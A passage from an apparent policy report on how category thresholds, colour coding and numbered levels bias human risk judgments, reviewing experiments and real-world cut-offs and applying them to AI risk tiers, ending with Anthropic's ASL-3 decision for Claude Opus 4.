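The remaining option is for committee members to write down their own estimates before they see the staff label. The label couldn't influence these estimates, which would be like those of the no-anchor groups in experiments. The final decision could still be biased, because members might move too far towards the label once they saw it, or stick too closely to their own first figure, which can itself act as an anchor. But the committee would have a record of what its members thought independently, and could ask anyone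 who changed their mind which evidence persuaded them.

This works for a staff label because the company can withhold it for a day, but everyone on the committee already knows the previous model's level. To help members judge how much weight that level deserves, the company could at least tell them how often its past models stayed at their predecessor's level.

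## Experiments on category boundaries, colours and risk matrices

An anchor moves a single estimate up or down, whereas a threshold can make two estimates on either side of it seem further apart than they are. Psychologists first studied this boundary effect with simple objects, and later experiments found it in product choices, coloured maps and possibly coloured risk matrices.

### Why a threshold widens a gap

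Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to judge the lengths of eight vertical lines. When the shorter lines had one label and the longer lines another, people judged the difference in length between the two groups to be larger than when the lines had no labels. Labels unrelated to length didn't have this effect. A later replication, *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, found the same pattern among Belgians and Americans who estimated lengths in inches or centimetres.

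One explanation comes from a model of memory by Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan, whose implications for such judgments Krueger (1994) examined. People who don't remember a value exactly mix it with what they know about its category. In a simple version:

estimate = w × remembered value + (1 − w) × category average

Suppose a threshold is set at a test score of 50, and that models below it average 25 and models above it average 75. A reader who gives the remembered score a weight of 0.9 and the category average a weight of 0.1 would recall a score of 48 as 45.7 and a score of 52 as 54.3, so the gap would grow from 4 points to 8.6. If the scores were 52 and 56, on the same side of the threshold, the gap would shrink from 4 points to 3.6.

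Mixing in the category average is sensible for someone who remembers a score only vaguely, because the average is informative, but there is no reason to do it when the exact scores are on the page.

The effect didn't appear when Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (*Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, 1998) taught people new categories for items that differed in only one respect, as AI models do on a single risk scale. In two further experiments, items in the same category came to seem more alike.

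Whether a bias appears can also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. According to *Border Bias*, people underestimate the danger from a disaster spreading from another American state, but not from one equally far away in their own state. Bourget, Carlson and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, reporting that the bias disappears when researchers analyse the answers as a continuous scale instead of splitting them into two groups.

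### Choices between labelled products

The most direct evidence that arbitrary thresholds change decisions comes from seven experiments at the University of Chicago, reported in *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes* (Wang, 2024). Wang gave people the exact numbers for each option and told them where the thresholds were, so the labels added no information about the options.

In the first experiment, 193 people chose between two studio flats. One was 500 square feet and four miles from the city centre, and the other was 400 square feet and two miles away. For half the participants, the rental website called a flat "large" above 450 square feet and "close" within five miles. The bigger flat was therefore large and close, while the other was small and close. For the rest, the thresholds were 350 square feet and three miles, which made both flats large but the bigger one far. Under the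 first pair of thresholds, 61% of people chose the bigger flat, compared with 29% under the second.

The table shows the results of all five experiments in which people chose between two options. In each, one pair of thresholds separated the options on the attribute where the listed option was better, and the other pair separated them on the attribute where it was worse.

| Choice | Listed option | Share choosing it when thresholds favoured it | Share when thresholds favoured the other option |
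|---|---|---|---|
| Studio flats | Larger | 61% | 29% |
| Yogurts | Lower in fat | 64% | 19% |
| Lotteries with real prizes | Larger prize | 72% | 41% |
| Smartphones | Longer battery life | 71% | 36% |
| Air conditioners | Lower electricity use | 65% | 2% |
| Air conditioners, random thresholds | Lower electricity use | 59% | 12% |

People might have chosen the bigger flat only because the words "large" and "close" matched what they had been asked to look for. Wang therefore marked the yogurts with two shades of blue instead of words, and the effect remained. A third group saw no colours, and 36% of them chose the lower-fat yogurt, so each pair of thresholds had changed what people chose.

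The effect persisted when participants could win real prizes. In the lottery experiment, 208 people chose between a 16% chance of 50 cents and a 26% chance of 25 cents, worth 8 cents and 6.5 cents on average. Winners received their prizes, though the stakes were tiny. When the thresholds favoured the second game, 59% chose it, compared with 28% when they favoured the first. In another experiment, 201 people said how much they would pay for each of two torches, knowing that one participant would receive the torch he or she valued more. When the thresholds favoured the longer-lasting torch, people offered $22 for it and $17 for the lighter one. With the other thresholds, they offered $20 for the longer-lasting torch and $22 for the lighter one, a difference that could be due to chance.

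The air conditioner experiment comes closest to the standard for showing a bias. Some of the 402 participants read that each letter in a list stood for a different threshold, then picked letters from it, so they had good reason to think the thresholds were arbitrary. They could also see the noise and electricity figures. Their choices still shifted by 47 percentage points, compared with 63 points among people who didn't know where the thresholds came from. Perhaps a quarter of the effect, then, came from people assuming that the thresholds meant something.

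Wang also tested a scale with only one attribute, which is more like a set of AI risk levels. 300 people imagined they were limiting their calories and rated how likely they were to buy each of five cupcakes, which contained from 110 to 190 calories. One bakery put a red label on cupcakes with at least 140 calories, and the other put one on those with at least 160. Everyone knew both rules. Only the 150-calorie cupcake was labelled differently by the two bakeries, and ratings differed between the bakeries mainly for that cupcake. It scored 4.95 out of 7 with a green label and 4.24 with a red one, a Cohen's d of 0.43.

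The cupcake result is probably a better guide to the size of the effect on AI risk judgments than the large shifts in the table. In the other experiments, people chose between options with opposite strengths, so a small change in how they saw the options could change their choice. In the smartphone, air conditioner and torch experiments, they also had to type in the thresholds before seeing the options, which must have drawn their attention to the thresholds.

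Wang's account of why people changed their choices has mixed support. After choosing a smartphone, people rated how much better each phone was on its stronger attribute. The gap in storage seemed larger to them when a threshold fell between the two phones (6.31 out of 7, compared with 5.28). The gap in battery life seemed almost the same either way (5.72 and 5.68). People may also have given these ratings partly to justify the choice they had already made.

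Thresholds seemed to bias people even when they judged familiar attributes. Separate groups of about 60 people said they knew attributes such as size, distance and calories well and felt confident judging them. If thresholds can change how people see the size of a flat, they could plausibly influence how people see a model's score on an unfamiliar biology test at least as much.

Wang expects the effect only when people agree on which side of a threshold is better. A safety committee would agree that a higher risk level is worse. But OpenAI's levels describe capability, and a customer who wants a powerful cybersecurity model might find "High" attractive. The label could then exaggerate both the committee's worry and the customer's enthusiasm.

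### Counting results instead of weighing them

Readers can sort evidence into two categories even when nobody has labelled it. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) reports six studies, with 1,851 people in total, in which participants tended to notice which way a piece of evidence pointed but gave too little attention to how strong it was.

In a study by Fisher and Keil, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, 605 people each read 17 claims on a topic such as a new drug. One claim might report that the drug made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. People's overall impressions followed the "imbalance score", their term for the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other. The first claim people read also influenced them. Fisher and Keil found the same tendency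 when people looked at bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, compared menu prices, and judged which factories emitted more carbon dioxide.

An evaluation report that gives a warning score for each test offers readers an obvious place to divide the results. Suppose two models, D and E, each take ten tests. D scores 2 points above the warning score on six tests and 20 points below it on the other four. E scores 20 points above it on four tests and 2 points below it on the other six. A reader who counts warnings would find D more worrying, because it has six and E has four. But D's scores average 6.8 points below the warning scores, while E's average 6.8 points above them.

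Counting prevents one faulty test from dominating the result, as it could in an average. But a count gives full weight to scores barely over the threshold, which are the most likely to be there by chance. If a reader has only a list of tests marked "passed" or "failed", counting may be the only option.

### Coloured risk matrices

Many designers colour the cells of a risk matrix, often green for low risks and red for high. Suppose an organisation can afford only one of two safety measures. The first moves a risk from a red cell to a yellow one. The second reduces another risk by more, but that risk stays in a yellow cell. Someone who sees the change from red to yellow as the bigger achievement may choose the less effective measure.

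Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested for this in two randomised controlled studies that compared coloured and uncoloured matrices. They measured people's priorities by making them choose between risk reductions and by asking how much they would pay for them. They also coloured the grid in two ways. Sutherland and Protopopescu write in *Which risk should I fix?* that the usual design gives each cell one colour, while the alternative splits some cells between colours.

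Proto and colleagues found what they called preliminary evidence that people put extra value on moving a risk across a colour boundary. In conclusions quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, they report that the effect did not appear consistently when they analysed risk reductions at different impact levels separately. Those analyses were exploratory, so they don't disprove the effect, but this inconsistency makes it a weak basis for predictions about AI.

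The effect was stronger in people who were better with numbers, and may have been present only in them. This is easier to explain by fuzzy-trace theory, which led the researchers to expect an effect of colour, than by poor arithmetic. According to the theory, people take in both the exact details and the gist of what they see, and often decide by the gist. "It went from red to yellow" is an easy gist to remember, even for someone who could do the sums. The less numerate participants may also have found the matrices so hard to read that they answered partly at random, which would hide any effect of colour.

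*Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor*, a study of 103 people with diabetes, found the opposite pattern. Among the 31 with the lowest numeracy, 18 said they would act on a high reading when the monitor showed it in colour, compared with 13 when it didn't. Colour made no difference among the most numerate. A difference of five people is too small to settle the matter, and colour on a glucose monitor may simply help someone recognise a dangerous reading. Still, developers shouldn't assume from Proto and colleagues' result that technical staff are the readers most at risk.

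Research on other effects of colour gives more reason for caution. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review, includes 50 results on whether seeing red before a test makes people perform worse. Of these, 28 showed no effect and seven were mixed.

### Darker bands on wildfire maps

A colour's darkness, as well as its hue, can affect decisions. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, showed people maps with shaded bands marking the probability that a wildfire would reach each area. A legend gave the probability for every shade, and an X marked a house. Participants decided whether to stay or evacuate. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents to evacuate, and lost 10 cents if they stayed and the house burned. The best strategy was to evacuate whenever the probability was 40% or more, although nobody told participants this.

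In the first experiment, with 96 people, darker shades meant higher risk on half the maps and lower risk on the rest. Without lines between the bands, people chose to evacuate 57% of the time when the low-risk bands were light and 63% when they were dark. Adding those lines almost eliminated the difference, so people might simply have had trouble telling the light bands apart.

To check, Matzen ran a second experiment that alternated light and dark bands, which made neighbouring bands easy to distinguish. Each band was light for half of the sixty participants and dark for the other half. People were more likely to evacuate from a band when it was dark. On the maps with six bands, the difference was statistically significant for all but one band. In some cases, people were more likely to evacuate from a darker band than from a lighter one with a higher probability of fire.

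Matzen concluded that darkness influenced decisions more than the numbers in the legend did. That may be true for neighbouring bands, where the numbers differ by 10 or 15 percentage points, but not necessarily for a 10% risk compared with a 90% one. The effect was weaker in a third experiment with a dark background, where the difference was significant only for bands near the middle of the scale. Matzen couldn't control the brightness of people's screens, and the shades differed slightly in hue as well as darkness.

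The map experiments are better evidence of a bias than the glucose study, because the legend gave people all the information they needed. They suggest that a developer who shades a table of AI risks from pale to dark could make the same estimate look more or less alarming. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones may have the same effect, depending on the shades a designer picks. A reader could also overvalue moving a model from red to yellow. No experiment here used an AI risk table, and the people who set AI policy usually have longer to decide than someone looking at a wildfire map.

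### Reading levels as equal steps

Numbered levels can mislead readers even without colour. The 2017 edition of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, an official list of threats such as floods and pandemics, numbered its likelihood levels from 1 to 5, although each level covers probabilities five times higher than the one below. Suppose flood defences move one risk from level 5 to level 4 and another from level 3 to level 2. Both risks drop by one level, but if the levels stand for relative likelihoods of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, the first falls by 500 units and the second by 20.

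*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested how well 2,699 members of the British public could use these matrices. Participants answered 18 questions about imaginary flood risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more.

The first experiment compared a written description with three kinds of risk matrix. People who read the description got 7.21 questions right on average. Those who saw the standard matrix averaged 7.60 and those who saw a matrix with square cells averaged 7.20, neither significantly better than the text. People who saw a "logarithmic" matrix, whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, averaged 7.75, which was significantly better than the text, but only by about half a question.

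Most people could read the matrix. The average score with the standard matrix was 6.80 on eight simpler questions, such as how likely a particular risk was. People had trouble when they needed to know how much two levels differed.

In the second experiment, the researchers told all 1,273 participants that each level was five times greater than the last. They labelled the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for some people and 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 for others. They also varied whether the key explaining each level was part of the matrix or text, or separate from it. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 18.

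| Format | Key | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | Separate | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix | Built in | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic matrix | Separate | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Logarithmic matrix | Built in | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text | Separate | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text | Built in | 7.09 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39, a Cohen's d of about 0.7. They helped in every format, and the difference between labels was much larger than any difference between a matrix and text. Part of the gain arose because people could read from the new labels how many times more likely one risk was than another. But the labels still helped when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that asked for this comparison.

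People who saw the new labels did slightly worse on the simple questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. The labels also fell well short of solving the problem, since even the best group got seven of the 18 comparisons wrong.

This is strong evidence that ordinary numbering hides the size of the steps, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the samples were large, and everyone knew the steps were fivefold. It is weaker evidence about experts, because in the first experiment the format made no significant difference among people who had used risk matrices before, though there were too few of them to rule out an effect. But experts do struggle with scales that multiply. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs.

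### Numbered levels for AI risks

The tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, numbered 1 to 3, look much like the first set of labels in that experiment. A reader could miss how much the risk differs between levels numbered this way. For example, suppose the thresholds are the earlier 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% a year, and typical models in the four levels have risks of 0.003%, 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%. One developer has a model at Level 1 and another at Level 4, and a second developer has two models at Level 3. Someone who averages the levels would give the first developer 2.5 and the second 3, and conclude that the second is more dangerous. But the first developer's risks add up to about 3%, and the second's to 0.6%.

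The same mistake could misdirect safety work. Moving a model from Level 4 to Level 3 would cut its yearly risk by 2.7 percentage points, while moving one from Level 2 to Level 1 would cut it by 0.027 points. A government might give both improvements equal credit because each lowers a model by one level, although the first prevents 100 times as much expected harm.

Real AI frameworks give readers less information than the flood experiment did. Sutherland and colleagues told people how large each step was, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its High and Critical levels by what a model can do and doesn't state the ratio between their risks. A developer would have to estimate such ratios before renaming the levels 1, 10 and 100. Words such as "High" and "Critical" may also affect readers differently from numbers, since readers have no figures to average but still can't tell how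 large a step is.

Thresholds could distort priorities even if readers had the underlying estimates. In the earlier example, model B has a yearly risk of 0.11% and model C has a yearly risk of 0.9%. If a developer has the budget for only one improvement, it could reduce B's risk to 0.09%, which would move B down a level, or reduce C's to 0.5%, which would leave C at the same level. The work on C would remove 20 times as much risk. If people value crossing a boundary for its own sake, as Proto and colleagues' results suggest they might, they could still choose B. The developer might also have a commercial reason to choose B if the lower level would free it from costly duties. A regulator who wants to reduce harm should choose C unless the change of level would bring some other safety benefit.

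Researchers should test for the boundary effect in people who have the estimates as well as the levels, such as safety committees and regulators. A researcher could show officials five models with different estimated risks, as Wang did with cupcakes, and randomly place the threshold just above or just below the middle one. The officials would know that the threshold was random and triggered no action. If they rated the middle model as more dangerous when it was over the threshold, that would show the bias. The study would need about 85 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for cupcakes.

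## How professionals and the public behave under existing cut-offs and warning scales

Doctors, skiers and security officials have used cut-offs and warning levels for decades. Researchers can rarely move a real threshold at random, as Wang did with cupcakes, but they can look for sudden changes in what people do at existing thresholds.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

A regression discontinuity study compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. For example, doctors classify a newborn under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight. A baby of 1,490 grams and one of 1,510 grams should be about equally healthy, so if hospitals spend much more on the lighter one, the classification is the likely reason.

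Heavier babies are generally healthier, so researchers also have to allow for the overall trend. They fit one line to the babies below the cut-off and another to those above it, then compare the two lines at the cut-off itself:

jump = height of the line for lighter babies at 1,500 g − height of the line for heavier babies at 1,500 g

Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off is fair only if nobody can choose which side a case falls on and nothing else changes at the cut-off. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) argues that birth weight meets the first condition, because nobody can predict it precisely enough to time a birth around 1,500 grams. The paper is more cautious about the 37-week cut-off for premature birth. Women know how far along they are and can sometimes schedule the delivery, so mothers on the two sides may differ.

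A jump in behaviour at a cut-off shows that the cut-off changed what people did, but not that they made a mistake. A nurse may order a scan simply because the hospital's protocol requires one for babies under 1,500 grams. The method also measures behaviour only near the cut-off, so it can't show whether people pay too little attention to differences within a level. It gives the best evidence of bias when the cut-off triggers no action and provides almost no new information.

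### Newborns around 1,500 grams

The 1,500-gram limit defines an official class of birth weight, but a 1985 report by the US Institute of Medicine described it as a convention without a biological basis. Almond and colleagues used hospital records from five American states to see whether it affected care. They estimated that treatment cost about $4,000 more just below the limit than just above it, where the average was nearly $40,000. Babies just below the limit also stayed in hospital one and a half to two days longer, on top of an average of 25 days. About a quarter of babies near the limit had an ultrasound scan, and the share was two to three percentage points higher just below it. The researchers found little sign of a difference in the use of ventilators or intensive care.

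Some of the extra care probably came from formal rules. For example, a manual used in Boston hospitals calls for routine ultrasound scans for babies under 1,500 grams. Doctors also know this limit well and may use it as a rule of thumb, and the study can't separate the two effects. Being classed as under the limit raised costs by only about 10%, perhaps partly because doctors could also see a baby's breathing, colour and other signs of health.

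Almond and colleagues then studied deaths in national records, which included about 202,000 births within three ounces (85 grams) of the limit. Among babies just above it, 5.53% died within a year. The researchers estimated that the rate was 0.95 percentage points lower just below it, although lighter babies are usually more likely to die. If that is right, babies just above the limit were missing out on care that could have saved some of them, for roughly $550,000 per life. Cases that narrowly miss any trigger can go without protection they need in the same way, and an AI model just below High might need safeguards almost as much as one just above it.

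Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) disputed the result in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*. They pointed out that many hospitals had recorded weights in whole ounces or multiples of 100 grams, and that babies with these rounded weights tended to be less healthy and to have less educated mothers. A recorded weight of exactly 1,500 grams counts as above the limit, and 53 ounces is 1,503 grams, so sicker babies were concentrated just above the line. That could produce a jump in deaths there even if the extra care made no difference. Barreca and colleagues found similar jumps at nearly every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, although most of these weights have no official meaning.

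One check is to drop the cases nearest the cut-off, which *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) calls a "donut hole" approach. If a few odd cases produced the jump, it should shrink or disappear. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011) reported in *Saving Babies?* that the estimates were highly sensitive to dropping these cases. Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2011) replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* that their estimates fell but remained large, and that dropping these babies made little difference in "low-quality" hospitals, where the effect was concentrated.

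*A Correction for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Group-Specific Mismeasurement* (Bartalotti, Brummet and Dieterle, 2019) kept the rounded weights but allowed for how far each might be from the true weight. *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) returned to dropping the cases nearest the limit. The table shows the estimated fall in one-year mortality just below the limit.

| Analysis | Fall in mortality (percentage points) | Standard error |
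|---|---|---|
| Almond and colleagues, all babies | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Barreca and colleagues, without multiples of 100 g | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Barreca and colleagues, without multiples of 100 g or whole ounces | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Bartalotti and colleagues, corrected for rounding | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Bartalotti and colleagues, corrected, without 1,497–1,503 g | −1.02 (a rise) | 1.10 |
| *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs*, without babies within 3 g | 0.16 | 0.28 |

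The estimate of zero doesn't refute the original result. Barreca and colleagues had to drop almost three quarters of the babies to get it, and with a standard error of 0.50, a true fall of 0.95 points is still just possible. The more precise estimate in the last row is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.95 points, but not with one of 0.67. The correction by Bartalotti and colleagues deals with misplaced weights, but not with the possibility that hospitals with crude scales treat sicker babies. The limit may have saved lives, but these data aren't enough to show whether it did.

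The evidence that the limit changed care is less contested. Barreca and colleagues re-examined the estimates of deaths but not the estimates of care, which rounded weights could also have distorted. *Estimating Inter-Generational Returns to Medical Care* (Clarke, Lillo Bustos and Tapia-Schythe, 2022) also found effects on newborns who qualified for treatment in Chile, where official policies assign it by birth weight.

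### Heart surgery around an 80th birthday

*Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) found that surgeons were less likely to perform a bypass on heart attack patients who had just turned 80 than on those about to, although guidelines don't recommend fewer bypasses from that age. Among Americans admitted to hospital with heart attacks between 2006 and 2012, surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of those admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday (308 of 4,426) and 5.3% of those admitted in the two weeks after it (265 of 5,036). The gap was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7), and there was no similar gap around the three birthdays before the 80th or the three after.

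The researchers attribute the gap to left-digit bias, the habit of judging a number by its first digit, which makes $4.99 seem much cheaper than $5.00. The same habit can make a patient aged 79 years and 50 weeks, who is "in their 70s", seem much younger than one aged 80 years and two weeks, who is "in their 80s".

This is better evidence of a boundary effect than the newborn study, because a surgeon learns almost nothing from a few weeks' difference in age and no rule takes effect at 80. But patients and their families may also feel differently about major surgery at 80, so it doesn't show whose judgment changed. According to Emery, the researchers didn't check whether patients who didn't have surgery received stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. A heart surgeon quoted in PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag* doubted that the analysis was detailed enough to act on.

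The later group was also 14% larger than the earlier one, which is far more than chance would normally produce over equal periods. Counting the birthday itself as an extra day would explain only about half of the difference. The patients' recorded characteristics were similar, but the groups may have differed in some way that wasn't recorded.

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 17.7% of the earlier group died within 30 days, compared with 19.8% of the later group, a difference of about 106 deaths among the later patients. If surgeons had kept operating at the earlier rate, they would have performed only about 85 more bypasses on the later group. Even if every one of those operations would have saved a life, they can't account for the whole difference. Chance, other changes in treatment or differences between the groups must explain the rest. Emery reports that the difference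 in deaths had faded after a year.

Round ages don't always affect decisions. In *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, Shurtz (2022) found that family doctors in Israel treated patients no differently just after a birthday ending in zero during standard visits, when they had clear information about the patient. When they saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they were more likely to order basic tests just after one of these birthdays. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 384,200 cardiac arrests in Japan that relatives had witnessed. Relatives were no more or less likely to give chest compressions when the patient had just passed 60, 70, 80 or 90. But *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* lists reports of round ages affecting other medical decisions, including kidney transplantation.

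The Israeli result is the most useful for AI because it suggests that boundaries, like the number of levels, most influence people who know little about the case.

### Skiers and the avalanche scale

Avalanche forecasters in North America rate the danger in each area as Low, Moderate, Considerable, High or Extreme, numbered from 1 to 5. Studies have found that the danger is two to four times as great at each level as at the one below, which makes Extreme 16 to 256 times as dangerous as Low.

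Most users don't realise that the steps in severity on the avalanche danger scale get larger towards the top. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) analysed an online survey of 3,195 people, mostly skiers and snowboarders who go into unpatrolled mountain terrain. Participants used sliders to rate the severity of each level from 0 (no hazard) to 100 (widespread, large avalanches). About 65% gave ratings that rose in roughly equal steps, 28% gave steps that got smaller towards the top, and only 7% gave steps that got larger. People with professional avalanche training were no more likely to get this right.

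This fits the flood experiment, in which ordinary numbering hid the size of the steps. But reading the levels as equal steps doesn't always make people underestimate danger. Suppose the five levels' true values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Someone who knows only the first two values and keeps adding 1 will put Extreme at 5, less than a third of its true value. Someone who knows the first and last values and spaces the others evenly will put Considerable at 8.5, about twice the true value. Morgan and colleagues described both ends of the slider to participants, so their survey doesn't show that people underestimate the top levels.

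People mostly become familiar with the lower levels of warning scales, as they do with AI risk levels. Avalanche Canada used the bottom three levels for over 90% of its forecasts between 2010 and 2019, and the top level, Extreme, for 0.1%.

Morgan and colleagues sorted participants by how they said they planned trips. About 90% fell into groups that typically based their decision at Considerable, the middle level, on the detailed forecast, so that level did not simply reassure people. The rating mattered more at the ends of the scale. About a third would go out at Low mainly because of the rating, and 91% would stay at home at Extreme, including 62% who would also stay at home at High. People who went out less often and had less training relied on the rating more.

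The survey found no obvious connection between how people pictured the scale and how they said they used it. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the travel advice printed beside each level may guide decisions more than people's sense of how severe the level is. If so, an AI developer could help readers by stating what each level requires, even if readers misjudge the distance between levels. The survey is limited evidence for this, because participants were keen volunteers who reported their own behaviour.

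The word "Considerable" also confuses people. When 35 people who didn't normally use avalanche forecasts put the scale's five words in order, nine made mistakes, seven of which involved "Considerable". An earlier survey by the polling company Ipsos Reid, described by Morgan and colleagues, tested new definitions of the levels. People chose safer terrain when they saw only the new definition of "Considerable", but went back to their old choices when the word appeared with it. If an AI developer tightens its definition of "High" without changing the name, readers might still interpret it the old way.

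Several researchers have proposed dropping Extreme from the avalanche danger scale because forecasters rarely use it and often get it wrong. Considerable would then sit in the upper half of a four-level scale and might seem more serious. By the same reasoning, the empty top tier that the European Union's Code of Practice requires could make the AI tiers below it seem milder. If Extreme were dropped, though, users would have to relearn the scale, and North America's would no longer match Europe's. Switzerland instead added sublevels in the winter of 2022/23, which in effect gave it 13 levels. In 2025, American avalanche organisations were still asking users how to improve their scale, according to Unofficial Networks' *Avalanche Danger Scale survey* (2025).

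### Why the United States dropped its terror alert colours

From 2002 to 2011, the US government published a terrorism threat level on a five-colour scale from green (low) to red (severe), with yellow ("elevated") in the middle. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted in 2009 that the government had never lowered the level to green or blue, so yellow was in effect the default. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* pages for 25 August 2009 and 2 November 2010 both show yellow for the country and orange for flights.

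A task force reviewed the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System in 2009. It found indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system", as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. The task force still saw "enduring merit" in a warning system, but wanted three levels instead of five and clearer definitions, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). Government Technology's *Revising the Homeland Security Color Coded Warning System* reported that members couldn't agree on whether to keep the colours. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the scale with alerts about particular threats.

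The compromise effect could help explain why the level stayed at yellow, since officials who were unsure how great the threat was might have found the middle easiest to defend. But it would not by itself explain why they kept flights at orange for long periods and never lowered the national level to blue, because a pull towards the middle should discourage moves in both directions.

Political risk explains this pattern better. An official who lowered the level shortly before an attack would face far more severe criticism than one who had left it at yellow. Raising the level required extra security work and could look like an attempt to frighten voters. Critics had already accused the government of using the system as a political tool. Yellow may have been the lowest level that was politically safe.

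A lack of guidance would have made it easier to leave the level at yellow. The task force's recommendations, reproduced by Security Debrief, include criteria for changing the level, a protocol for applying them to new information, and dedicated staff, which the system had never had. Without clear criteria, no one is required to lower a level in response to any particular evidence. This explains why the level didn't move, but not why it settled at yellow.

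The public had little guidance either. In August 2009 the department advised people to prepare an emergency kit, stay vigilant and report suspicious activity, all sensible at any threat level. The scale was more useful to police forces, which could tie specific measures to it. The task force recognised that the public and institutions were separate audiences.

The threat may also really have stayed at yellow for years, but outsiders couldn't tell because they had no clear criteria to check the level against. Political risk and missing criteria are enough to explain the record without the compromise effect, though one scale in one country can't rule that effect out. A scale with yellow at the bottom would have been a better test. If officials had still chosen yellow, that would suggest they were avoiding blame, while a move up to orange, the new middle level, would suggest the compromise effect.

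### How these settings compare with AI governance

| Setting | Who sets the level | Number of cases | Feedback | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | Medical convention and a weighing scale | About 202,000 births near the limit | Survival, within days or months | One life at a time |
| Heart surgery | Nobody, since 80 is only a round number | 9,462 patients | Survival, within weeks | One life at a time |
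| Avalanches | Public forecasters | Frequent forecasts every winter | Next-day checks for forecasters, very little for skiers | Usually a few lives |
| Terror alerts | A government department | One national level | Very little, since attacks are rare | Up to thousands of lives |
| AI risk levels | Mostly the developers | A few major models a year for each developer | Very little about catastrophes | Thousands of lives or more |

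Of the existing cut-offs and warning scales, terror alerts are the most similar to AI risk levels. In both cases, a few people make a few decisions about rare disasters, and they seldom learn whether they were right. If a model rated High causes no catastrophe, its safeguards may have worked, or it may never have been dangerous enough to need them.

Better feedback might still not reveal a bias. Surgeons see many patients and learn what happens to them, but no surgeon could notice a gap as small as the one at age 80. A researcher would need about 3,100 patients on each side of the 80th birthday to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and no developer will ever have that many models near a threshold.

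Regression discontinuity would also fail for AI models because developers can influence which side of a threshold a model falls on. A developer chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides when to stop improving the model, whereas parents can't adjust a baby's weight to the gram. Models on either side of a threshold may therefore differ in much more than their scores.

The people who set the levels also have different incentives. Security officials had good reason to avoid lowering the terror alert. AI developers have a commercial reason to avoid raising a model's level, but they also risk blame if they miss a danger. The terror alerts suggest that when criteria are vague, a level may settle wherever it causes the least trouble for the people who set it, which for AI need not be the middle of the scale.

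## What AI developers did when models came near a threshold

For a few decisions by AI developers, the public record is detailed enough to examine why a model was assigned a particular level. There are four plausible explanations. The decision-makers may have misjudged the evidence because of how the scale was divided or labelled. They may have wanted to avoid a level's consequences or benefit from them. They may have followed a rule written in advance, or they may have learned something new about the model. Several explanations can be true at once, so the most useful observations are those that only one explanation predicts.

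### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was protecting Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). These include filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers and security measures against theft of the model. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

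Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and said it might return to the weaker ASL-2 safeguards if further study showed they were enough. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

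Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below it. That version was eight days old, but it differed from the previous one only in a footnote, so Anthropic had written the rule before it had Opus 4's results.

After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model even if it had not yet found that the protections were necessary. It wanted to be prepared and to start improving the safeguards early. The rule therefore doesn't explain why the safeguards were ready, and Opus 4's test results can't have been the original reason for preparing them.

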